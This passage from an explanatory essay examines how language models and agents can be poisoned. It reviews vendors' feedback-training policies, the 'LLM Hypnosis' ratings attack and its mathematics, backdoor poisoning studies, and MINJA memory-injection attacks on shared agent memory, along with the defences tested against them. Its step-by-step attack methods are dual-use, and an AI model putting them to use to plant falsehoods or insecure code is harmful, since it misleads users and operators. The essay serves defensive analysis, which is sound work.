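How much of this material is used for training depends partly on settings that few users probably look at. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that the company may train on conversations with ChatGPT unless the user opts out. Users can opt out through a privacy portal or by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", a setting described in OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. Temporary chats are exempt, and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

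Google describes a similar arrangement in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 29 June 2026, and in questions and answers updated on 10 August. Google may train on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Unless the user sends feedback, it doesn't train on temporary chats or on new chats started while the setting is off.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, asks users whether it may train on their chats. It previously did not train on them by default, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms and decide. The company keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as it stood in August 2026, exempts incognito chats but lets the company train its safety models on conversations flagged for safety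 review.

If a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) shows that the company already treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission before its new terms. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may use it together with the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Someone who wants to influence a model can therefore choose which conversations to submit, although none of the companies promises to train on them.

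Meta's rules depend more on where the user lives. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU users' conversations with Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and Fortune (2025) gave the starting date as 27 May. People in the EU can object through a form, which Meta describes in one place as covering public data and in another as covering their data more generally, so it isn't clear whether objecting keeps chats with the assistant out of training. The company said it had trained this way in other regions since launch, but mentioned no form for people there. In March 2026 it added that it may train on private messages if someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) lists feedback among the data that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers.

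Some privacy protections may make hostile raters harder to catch. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. These measures protect honest users who rate embarrassing conversations. But the trust scores that Meta's researchers tested on BlenderBot 3 depend on knowing which ratings came from the same person, so a company would have to check for suspicious accounts before removing names.

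## The MIT experiment: planting false answers through ratings

Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported an attack on a model through ratings, and it isn't obvious how one would work, since users who only rate answers can't write them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at MIT, found a way in the laboratory and described it in *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper first posted in July 2025 and since revised. In the revised abstract, they claim that a single ordinary user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes" in a model using only prompts and ratings. Their results support this fairly well for insecure computer code and much less well for false facts.

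### How approval can plant an answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The attacker writes a request that offers the false answer as one possibility and leaves the model about as likely to give an ordinary one. They send it many times, giving a thumbs up when the false answer appears and a thumbs down when it doesn't. The attacker only rates answers the model wrote, but training on those ratings makes the false answer more likely.

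A little algebra shows why an even split suits the attacker. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and gives the false one with probability *p*. It computes *p* from an internal score *s*, using a function that turns any number into a probability. Raising *s* slightly increases log *p* at a rate of 1 − *p*, so that is how hard an approved false answer pushes the score up. A rejected ordinary answer pushes it up at a rate of *p*. The attacker gets a false answer with probability *p* and an ordinary one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push per request is

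$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when *p* is one half, about 0.02 when *p* is 1%, and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. An attacker can't approve a false answer that never appears, and approving one that always appears teaches the model nothing.

Hillel and colleagues checked that models would comply with such requests. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave the planted answer 47% and 68% of the time, respectively. GPT-5, which the researchers used only for this check and did not train, gave it 43% of the time.

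Other users will ask a plain question, never the attacker's odd request, so the attack succeeds only if what the model learned from that request also changes how it answers the plain question. The training formula doesn't guarantee this.

Tay could repeat a user's sentence without learning from it. But a chatbot does learn from a sentence it repeats if the user can rate that sentence and the developer trains the chatbot on the rating.

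### Two ways to train on ratings

The MIT group tested two training methods, KTO and DPO. Both use the ratio that appeared in Optimus's formula, between the current probability π of a reply *y* to a request *x* and its probability π₀ before this round of training. Its logarithm measures how much training has changed the reply's probability:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

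This is zero at the start, positive for replies that have become more likely and negative for those that have become less likely.

KTO learns from single ratings, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Its name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted that idea to language models. In the simple form that the MIT group used, training tries to reduce

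$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z\,]\big)$$

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly further changes stop paying off. The reference point *z* measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its original behaviour. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by attaching replies to the wrong requests and checking how much more likely those mismatched replies have become.

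If β is 0.1 and training makes an approved reply ten times as likely, *r* is about 2.3. If *z* is still zero, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. But if the model has started giving popular replies to everybody, *z* rises too. Once *z* reaches 2.3, the loss is back at 0.5, so the model achieves a lower loss by learning which requests the reply suits.

Optimus used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to steer a chatbot away from toxic replies. DPO needs two replies to the same request and a record of which one is preferred, and only the difference between their values of *r* matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from a standard model of human choice, in which the chance that somebody prefers one reply depends on the difference between the two replies' rewards. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate those rewards,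 but DPO uses β times *r* instead. It also gives more weight to pairs that the chatbot still ranks the wrong way round, so a confident mistake gets a larger correction.

KTO suits an ordinary thumbs-up button better than DPO, which requires the operator to show users two answers side by side or pair up answers afterwards. Both methods treat a troll's rating exactly like an honest user's unless the operator filters or reweights the ratings first.

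The even split between answers explains the choice of prompts better than Hillel and colleagues' claim that their attack works by selecting prompts for which *r* starts near zero. That claim can't be the whole explanation, because *r* starts at zero for every reply to every prompt when training begins from the reference model.

### What the researchers tested

Most of the training sets held 2,000 rated examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for other users' feedback. The researchers define the poisoning ratio as the proportion of poisoned examples to ordinary ones, but they usually report the poisoned share of the whole set, which is 10% here. Their main results are for the Zephyr model trained with KTO.

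The attacker tried to plant claims about an invented animal called a wag, false financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in a major American share index, and a preference for insecure code. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is talking to the genuine website, which would let someone intercept the data.

According to the paper's appendix, a program assembled the attacker's examples from templates and assigned the ratings. The researchers therefore tested separately whether models would give the planted answers. Real answers would probably have been messier, since Zephyr sometimes added other text, and the researchers counted an answer as a success even if it mixed the falsehood with correct information.

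They tested the trained models in two ways. In the two-choice test, the model had to pick between a planted answer and an ordinary one. In the open-ended test, it answered a plain question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed signs of the poisoning. These were the results with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000:

| What the attacker planted | Two-choice test before | Two-choice test after | Open-ended answers after |
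|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, plain question left out of the attacker's request | 5% | 51% | Little or no effect |
| Invented animal, plain question included | 5% | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

Including the plain question in the attacker's request probably helped because it made the training examples more like what other users would ask.

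The attack also did little damage to the model's general knowledge. The model scored 63.2% on TinyMMLU, a short test of academic subjects, before the attack about the invented animal and around 60% after it. An operator who looked only at general test scores would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

### What a two-choice test can show

A model that picked between the two statements at random would score 50%, so the rise from 5% to 51% is less impressive than it looks. Before the attack, the model nearly always rejected the claim that wags exist. Afterwards, it may have accepted the claim about half the time, or it may have had no preference between the two statements. Having no preference would still be harmful, but it wouldn't be enough for an attacker who wants people to believe in wags. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false claim.

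The 53% figure for insecure code has the same problem. The main text describes a test with two answers, while the appendix describes one with three, where random choice would give 33%. The open-ended result matters more here.

It is also unclear how many of the test statements were new to the model. Hillel and colleagues write that they split the material into training and test sets, but their published settings list a single file of planted statements for both. If some statements appeared in both sets, the model could have recognised sentences it had already learned to prefer, which would be much easier than answering a question about wags.

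After the attack, the model chose false financial news at the highest rate, but that rate also started highest, at 34%. The researchers argue that this baseline makes their result conservative, because the attack had to overcome a model that was already unreliable. But a model that is already unsure seems easier to sway. The odds of choosing the false news rose about eightfold, from roughly 0.5 to 4.2. The odds of choosing the claim about the animal rose about 35-fold in the stronger variant, so the attack changed the model's preference more there, even though the final rate was lower.

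### Why most false facts did not appear in open-ended answers

People usually ask a chatbot open-ended questions, such as what a wag is, rather than giving it two statements to choose from. In the ordinary experiments, the attacked model still answered such questions much as it had before. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% and 40% of them poisoned. Even the largest combination, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, did not get the invented animal or the false news into the model's answers to any notable extent.

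The planted answers began to appear only with an extreme amount of poison. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, 16% of the answers were poisoned. The researchers call this experiment preliminary. The *LLM Hypnosis* workshop poster gives lower figures for large volumes of data, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for false news. Supplying half of all the feedback would be very hard in a large public service, and most users would still get an ordinary answer.

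The training method can teach false facts if the attacker has more access. Hillel and colleagues also tested an attack by an insider who could put the false answer directly beneath the plain question in the training data. With the same 10% share of poisoned data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. So the ratings attack seems to be weak mainly because what the model learns from the attacker's contrived request doesn't carry over well to the plain question.

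The two kinds of test also used different training settings, which makes their results harder to compare. The learning rate determines how much the model changes after each group of examples. For the two-choice tests, the MIT group set it to 0.0001 and went through the data once. For the open-ended tests, they set it to 0.00002 and went through the data three times, to prevent the model from collapsing. Part of the gap between the results may therefore come from the training rather than the type of question.

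Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about 0.000005 for KTO on a model of this size. The MIT group used twenty times that rate in the two-choice tests and four times that rate in the open-ended ones. A company that used a lower rate might see a smaller effect from the same number of hostile ratings.

Insecure code was the big exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think this was easier because the model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make one familiar habit more common than another. To describe a wag as an animal, the model has to replace its usual answer with a claim it would not otherwise make. That explanation fits the results, though the paper doesn't report how often the model wrote insecure code in the open-ended test before the attack. The paper's examples also use the same cryptocurrency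 exchange in the attacker's request and the test question, so it's unclear whether the habit spread to code for other websites.

A user may not notice this kind of planted answer, because the program still runs. Someone who reads that share prices have collapsed can look at another source, but a beginner who receives working code has little reason to check one setting in it and might even give it a thumbs up.

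### A much smaller effect under DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, again with 2,000 examples and 10% poison. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but their numbers don't support this. The model chose the planted claim in 11% of two-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Their wording doesn't make it fully clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. Even if it is the increase, the final rate was about 16%, far below the 51% and 65% under KTO.

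DPO may resist the attack better, or it may have taught the model less of everything under these settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an earlier stage of Zephyr on UltraFeedback with each method. KTO raised the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 39% to 53.5%, while DPO raised it only to 40%. They also found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO. The MIT group matched the settings as closely as they could, changing them only where DPO needed it to train stably, but they don't list the learning rate they ended up with. A fair comparison would tune both methods until they learned equally well from honest ratings, then add the hostile ones.

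### From the laboratory to a real service

Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial product. They say they contacted the major providers, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Companies can also train their models differently. For Meta AI, Meta first used hearts to train a separate reward model, so a planted answer would have had to influence that model before it could affect the assistant.

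The claim about a single user depends on how an operator treats accounts. If each request had a 68% chance of producing the planted answer, one person would need about 294 requests to collect 200 approvals, which is tedious but feasible. If the operator accepted at most three ratings from each account, the same attack would take 67 accounts. The simulated examples included no account information, so the experiment can't show whether the trust scores tested on BlenderBot 3 would have caught the attacker.

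Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. Their version of the attack leaves an obvious trace, because the request has to contain or describe the answer that the attacker wants. An operator could exclude ratings from training when the reply mostly repeats the user's own words. This would also exclude ratings from people who asked the assistant to correct a paragraph or fill in a form, but the operator could still serve them normally. Attackers would then look for less direct requests, and nobody knows how much using them would weaken the attack.

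The experiment mainly shows that the planted preference lasted after the attacker's request was gone, and the word "persistent" in the abstract should be read in that limited sense. The researchers describe no test of the poisoned model after another round of training on honest ratings. A service that retrains its model every month might gradually remove the false answer, or might keep it because no honest user ever rates an answer on the subject.

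### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

In the experiment with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of two-choice tests, compared with 34% before the attack. They concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If so, a popular service with much honest feedback would be no safer than a small one.

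In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe much larger experiments on the same question. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received more text, as is usual.

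In every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, when it was trained on the usual amount of text for its size. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share of poisoned text was more than twenty times as large for the smallest model.

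Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service for customizing models.

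The fine-tuning result is closer to the MIT experiment than the pretraining result is, because it concerns a model that has already learned to converse. But Souly and colleagues gave their attacker complete control over the poisoned examples, including the answers, while the MIT attacker can only rate what the model produces. Their backdoor also used a trigger that never appeared in ordinary data, whereas the MIT attacker wanted to change the answers to questions that contain no trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test ratings, so an operator can't use their numbers to work out how many hostile ratings are dangerous.

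The arithmetic for simple chatbots suggests a way to reconcile the number with the share. In a simple chatbot, hostile entries compete only with ordinary entries for the same question, so a thousand friendly replies to "hello" do not offset hostile replies to the name of a pupil whom only her bullies have mentioned.

Something similar may happen in a language model. Suppose an attacker plants 100 false answers about a share index among 10,000 ordinary examples. If none of the ordinary examples concerns the index, the attacker has supplied all of this training round's examples on the subject. If 300 of them give correct answers about it, the attacker's share falls to 25%. In both cases, the attacker has supplied about 1% of all the examples. UltraFeedback is a general collection, so it probably contained few examples that directly contradicted the false headlines. Hillel and colleagues give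 much the same explanation, suggesting that the ordinary feedback mostly pulled the model in unrelated directions.

The design of the fine-tuning experiment also fits this reading. For every poisoned example containing the trigger, Souly and colleagues always included one refusal of a harmful request without it. The extra data, up to 100,000 examples, consisted of harmless instructions, so they added unrelated material without adding more that contradicted the attack.

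A direct test would keep the hostile ratings fixed and add honest ratings of answers to the attacked question. Neither group did this. Until someone does, it seems safest to assume that a large amount of honest feedback protects common questions better than rare ones.

In the MIT group's open-ended tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 failed to plant a false fact, although 100 out of 10,000 had worked in the two-choice test. An attack's success can depend less on the number of examples than on what the attacker wants the model to say and how directly the examples teach it.

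Souly and colleagues are also cautious about how long a backdoor lasts. In a separate experiment, a model switched from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that a commercial assistant receives.

### A guarantee for much simpler programs

The evidence for the defences described so far comes from experiments, and an attacker can try something the experimenters didn't. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead proves an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do with any strategy. It calls such a limit a certificate of robustness.

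Their attacker is stronger than the MIT group's in one respect. The learning program updates itself after each item of data, and the attacker can watch every update and choose the next poisoned item accordingly. Such an attacker could behave well for weeks and then start lying, a case that the trust scores for BlenderBot 3 did not cover.

The attacker faces two restrictions. Each item has a fixed chance, called ε, of coming from the attacker, and the attacker must choose it from a known set of permitted values. Let θ be the program's current parameters, *z* the poisoned item the attacker has ready, θ′ the parameters after the update, and ℓ(θ) the harm done by a program with parameters θ. Bose and colleagues proved that, for any function λ, the long-run average harm is at most

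$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over chance. The function λ works rather like a bank balance. If the expression in brackets never exceeds some number *C*, the harm at each step is at most *C* plus whatever the program has withdrawn from the balance. Over many steps the deposits and withdrawals cancel, apart from the difference between the first balance and the last. Divided by a large number of steps, that difference becomes negligible, and the average harm can't exceed *C*.

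Here is a simple case. A program keeps a running average of scores from 0 to 10. It replaces its estimate θ with (1 − η)θ + η times the new score, where η is a small step size. Honest users give 6 on average, and 5% of scores come from an attacker who wants to push the estimate up. Take the estimate itself as the harm and choose λ(θ) = θ/η. The terms that contain θ then cancel, which leaves

$$0.95 \times 6 + 0.05\,z$$

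The attacker's best score is 10, so the long-run average of the estimate can't exceed 6.2. By the same reasoning, an attacker can't push it below 5.7. Watching the program and timing the scores doesn't help in either direction.

Bose and colleagues worked out practical certificates for estimating several averages at once, where this example has only one, and for sorting items into two classes with a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They also used the certificates to tune defences, such as adding random noise to each update, so that the program lost as little accuracy as possible on honest data for a given level of protection.

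The theorem covers any program that learns step by step, including, in principle, a chatbot. But applying it requires finding the worst case over every possible setting of the parameters, and a model like Zephyr has 7 billion parameters. Bose and colleagues leave such extensions to future work.

The certificate also depends on knowing ε, and for a chatbot the attacker's share of all ratings may be the wrong value to use. An attacker might supply 5% of all ratings but every rating on one obscure subject. ε would then be 1 for the running average of scores on that subject, and the guaranteed upper limit would rise from 6.2 to 10, the highest possible score.

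## Shared memory in AI agents: stored answers reused for other people

A hostile rating has no effect until the operator next trains the model. An attacker can influence some language-model agents sooner, because they save past requests and answers and reuse them, much as the old retrieval chatbots did. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a database or a web browser. When a new request arrives, one of these agents searches its memory for similar requests and adds them, with their answers, to the model's prompt as examples. A bad record can therefore mislead the next person who makes a similar request.

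That person can be a stranger only if users share the memory, as SimSimi's users share its replies.

### One retrieval, step by step

Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patients, and its memory holds four records. Staff created three of them by asking ordinary questions. An attacker created the other, which falsely claims that patient 14's data has moved to patient 52's file. A nurse now asks how long patient 14 was in intensive care. The agent scores each stored request for its similarity to hers. These scores are invented:

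| Stored request | Similarity |
|---|---|
| How long was patient 14 in hospital? | 0.90 |
| How long was patient 30 in intensive care? | 0.85 |
| How long was patient 14 on the ward? (with the false claim attached) | 0.75 |
| Which drugs does patient 14 take? | 0.70 |

The model does not receive the false claim if the agent retrieves only two records. With three, it receives the claim alongside two genuine examples and may look up patient 52 instead.

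The attack works better if the claim is in the stored answer rather than the stored request. The request then reads much like the nurse's, scores perhaps 0.95 and ranks first, so the agent uses the record even if it retrieves only one. Genuine records can lower a hostile record's rank. If staff had asked two more questions that scored above 0.75, the hostile record in the table would have dropped to fifth place.

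SimSimi repeats a stored reply word for word, but the agent's model writes a new answer after reading everything the search returned. The agent can therefore answer correctly even when the search returns a hostile record.

### An attack by an ordinary user

Earlier attacks on agents' memories relied on the attacker being able to write directly to the database. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant records just by making requests, an attack they call MINJA. The attacker asks about the victim, such as a particular patient, and adds a plausible reason for using somebody else's data. The agent repeats this reason in its reasoning and saves it. The attacker then gradually removes the reason from the requests, until the stored requests look ordinary and only the stored reasoning is false.

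They tested three agents, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to look things up in hospital databases, RAP shops in WebShop (the simulated shop that Kongsilp also used), and a third agent answers multiple-choice exam questions. Each test had nine victims. For each victim, the attacker made 15 requests, or 10 in the exam test, mixed in among 50 or 30 ordinary ones. The injection success rate is the share of the attacker's requests that made the agent produce the intended false working. The attack success rate is the share of later questions about the victim that did so without the attacker's help.

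| Agent and model | What the attacker wanted | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | Another patient's data | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | Another medicine | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Another product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Another product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent, GPT-4 | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam agent, GPT-4o | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

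Success rates averaged 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack. Accuracy on questions unrelated to the victim fell by less than two percentage points in the hospital and shopping tests, and by ten in the exam test. A hospital that checked its agent on a sample of ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the attack.

RAP saves a record only if the user was satisfied with the purchase. This is a limited safeguard because the attacker is the user, and can choose to be satisfied with any purchase that helps the attack.

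The set-up gives the attacker an important advantage because none of the 50 ordinary requests mentioned the victim. Nearly all the agent's information about that patient or product therefore came from the attacker.

### Does a memory full of genuine records resist?

Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 while keeping the number of attacker requests the same. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the aim was to swap patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medicines and from 98.9% to 97.8% for shopping. They suspect that because questions about patients are short and similar, a record about one patient can take the place of a hostile record about another, as patient 30's record does in the table above.

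Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital agent with two smaller models. When the memory started empty, two hostile requests achieved success rates of 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers first put six genuine records in the memory, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. Llama still accepted almost every planted instruction, so it seems to have followed the genuine examples despite the false one.

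Retrieving more records undid part of this protection. With ten records instead of three, the attack worked 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. By then the attacker had made four requests, so if each run started from the same six records, the memory held ten records and the agent was reading all of them.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to attack. That is a lot to infer from one pair of patients and six genuine records, and in a test with a larger memory, attacks often succeeded. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) raised the number of genuine records from 100 to 3,000, with five retrieved each time. In the worst-hit setting, the share of cases in which the agent retrieved the planted text fell from 99% to 77%, and across settings the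 agent still acted on it 59% to 69% of the time. With 1,000 records, retrieving one record instead of five roughly halved the attack's success rate, from 67–73% to 34–39%. Unlike the attack Sunil and colleagues tested, however, this one used optimised text that reached the agent through its tools rather than through a user's requests.

These results are compatible if genuine records mainly protect the subjects they are about. Two records about the victim gave more protection in Sunil's test than 75 extra records about other things did in Dong's shopping test. If so, a patient admitted this morning would not be as safe as one whom staff ask about every day, who would be fairly safe, however large the memory of the hospital's agent. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying only the number of genuine records about the victim.

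### Private memory and shared memory

A private memory holds one user's records and serves only that user, so a user who plants a falsehood in it misleads nobody else. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) dismisses attacks like MINJA as impractical because it assumes that the attacker would need the victim's login. That is true of private memory, but an attacker can plant falsehoods in shared memory from their own account. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but then not every user could carry out the attack.

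Private memory is still exposed to outsiders. If an agent reads a web page for its owner and saves what it finds, whoever wrote the page has added content to the agent's memory.

ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" only lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations. It doesn't make one user's saved notes available for retrieval in another user's chat. Dong and colleagues mistakenly claim that the setting lets all users share their saved memories, and they give ChatGPT as an example of a commercial product with shared memory.

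GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a shared memory. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory stores facts about a repository (a project's collection of code), such as its naming conventions or build commands, and makes them available to everyone who uses the feature on that repository. Users' personal preferences stay private. The guide for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, warns that repository facts are "shared, not private notes". The feature is still in public preview, but it has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

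Copilot users share notes about code, not complete answers to other people's questions. No major provider's documentation appears to describe a general-purpose assistant that retrieves answers from one user's conversations to help a stranger. The danger Dong and colleagues measured therefore applies mainly to agents that companies, hospitals or research groups build for their own staff, and outsiders can't easily count these agents.

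### How Copilot checks its shared notes

Copilot creates a repository fact only in response to someone who already has permission to change the code. Such a person has little incentive to attack the memory, because they could do more damage by changing the code. Outsiders may still have an indirect route. Anyone can propose a change to an open project, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can pick up facts from proposals the project never accepted. If a trusted member asks Copilot to review an outsider's proposal, the outsider's text could presumably end up in the memory.

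The main protection is to check a stored fact just before using it. Copilot saves each fact with references to the lines of code that support it. Before applying the fact, it reads those lines in the current version of the code and drops or corrects the fact if they no longer support it. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts whose references pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that its agents caught the contradictions in every test case. It doesn't give the number of cases, and a false fact with a broken reference is about the easiest kind to catch. A misleading interpretation of a real line would be a harder test.

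An agent can check a stored memory this way only if it has a source to compare it with. Copilot can open the code, and a hospital agent could look up whether patient 14's data has really moved, but a chatbot that has stored a remark about a pupil has no such source.

GitHub also ran a randomised trial, in which developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The trial compared memory with no memory, so it doesn't show how much an operator would lose by giving each user a separate memory.

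### Shared records that mislead without an attacker

Separate memories also help keep honest users from misleading each other. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves that definition. When a colleague who means the calendar year asks for the count, the agent gives the wrong number, with no sign that it used someone else's definition.

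In the three tests, between 57% and 71% of later answers got worse. Those figures don't measure how often this happens at work, because the researchers wrote earlier requests that could cause trouble and paired them with related questions. But they do show that GPT-4o rarely accounted for the possibility that a colleague's habit might not apply to everyone.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each record before storage, leaving out personal definitions and preferences. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% for an agent in a Slack workspace, where the shared memory was a conversation. The rate fell only from 71% to 33% for one of the hospital databases, where records also contained program code, in which a rounding rule is easier to miss than in a sentence.

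Some designers try to keep the benefits of shared memory by pooling experience of how to do tasks while keeping each user's preferences separate. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes such a system, and GitHub made a similar split when it added private preferences to Copilot in May 2026. This should help with honest misunderstandings, but it doesn't stop a user from deliberately submitting a false "experience".

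### Screening what goes in

Where users do share a memory, the operator can try to keep hostile records out of it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each request. When given an instruction written for the hospital attack, it flagged 131 of 135 hostile requests about patients, but none of the 135 in the shop. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the hostile requests about patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones, and it still missed more than half of the hostile requests in the shop.

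Plain lies are even harder to filter out than hidden instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted ordinary false sentences in an agent's memory, such as a statement that the user has 15 playlists when the real number is 20. The lies made up 1.2% of the records, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The memory's filters had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but they refused none of the 360 lies. A filter that reads only the sentence can't check whether the number is right. The 1.2% figure is a little misleading, though, because Karunanidhi wrote three lies for each test question, so lies were not rare among the records on the tested subjects.

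Karunanidhi's company makes the memory system in question, which then has to rely on ranking. It adds up a record's similarity to the question and its trustworthiness, which depends on where the record came from. If *w* is the weight on similarity and *P* the penalty for an untrusted source, an untrusted record with similarity *u* outranks a trusted one with similarity *t* when

$$u - t > \frac{P}{w}$$

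With the product's default settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The lies were worded like the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. A larger penalty of 0.245, with *w* at 0.45, raised the threshold to about 0.54. That kept out the lies, but also nearly everything else from untrusted sources. When the correct information came from such a source, accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted records instead, but hasn't built this.

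Karunanidhi deserves credit for reporting results so unflattering to the product. The results also understate the problem for shared memory, because the system treats users' own messages as trusted and so would not apply the penalty to a MINJA attacker.

### Recording who wrote each entry

Signatures are a stricter way to track where a record came from. In *SMSR* (2026), whenever the server saves a record, it attaches a code computed from the record and a secret key, and the agent ignores records without a valid code. Someone who breaks into the database but lacks the key has practically no chance of forging a valid code. Signatures don't stop MINJA, because in that attack the agent itself saves the hostile record, and the server would sign it like any other.

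Summarizing can also hide where information came from. If an agent reads an outsider's document and saves a summary under its user's name, the record has a valid signature but doesn't mention the outsider. *MemLineage* (2026) tracks what each record was derived from and blocks sensitive actions that rely, directly or indirectly, on an untrusted source.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records each entry's author and gives every author a trust score. It also tests the case that Ju and colleagues left out, in which an author behaves well for a while and then turns hostile. The author in this test was a software agent, and its score fell by 72%. But the score falls gradually as bad entries accumulate, so other agents could use some of those entries before the score is low enough to matter.

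### Trust scores and expiry

Sunil and colleagues scored each record rather than its author, combining a language model's judgement of the answer with several automatic checks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, which kept hostile records out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, though 54 of them were hostile. The checks even included a comparison with the correct answers, which a real operator wouldn't have.

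Their system also lowered a record's trust as it aged, but in a simulation this removed none of the 82. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry is a weak defence against someone who can plant a record just before the victim asks. Copilot deletes facts that nobody has used for 28 days, but the clock may restart when it checks a fact and uses it, in which case popular facts stay.

### Newer models and the price of defending them

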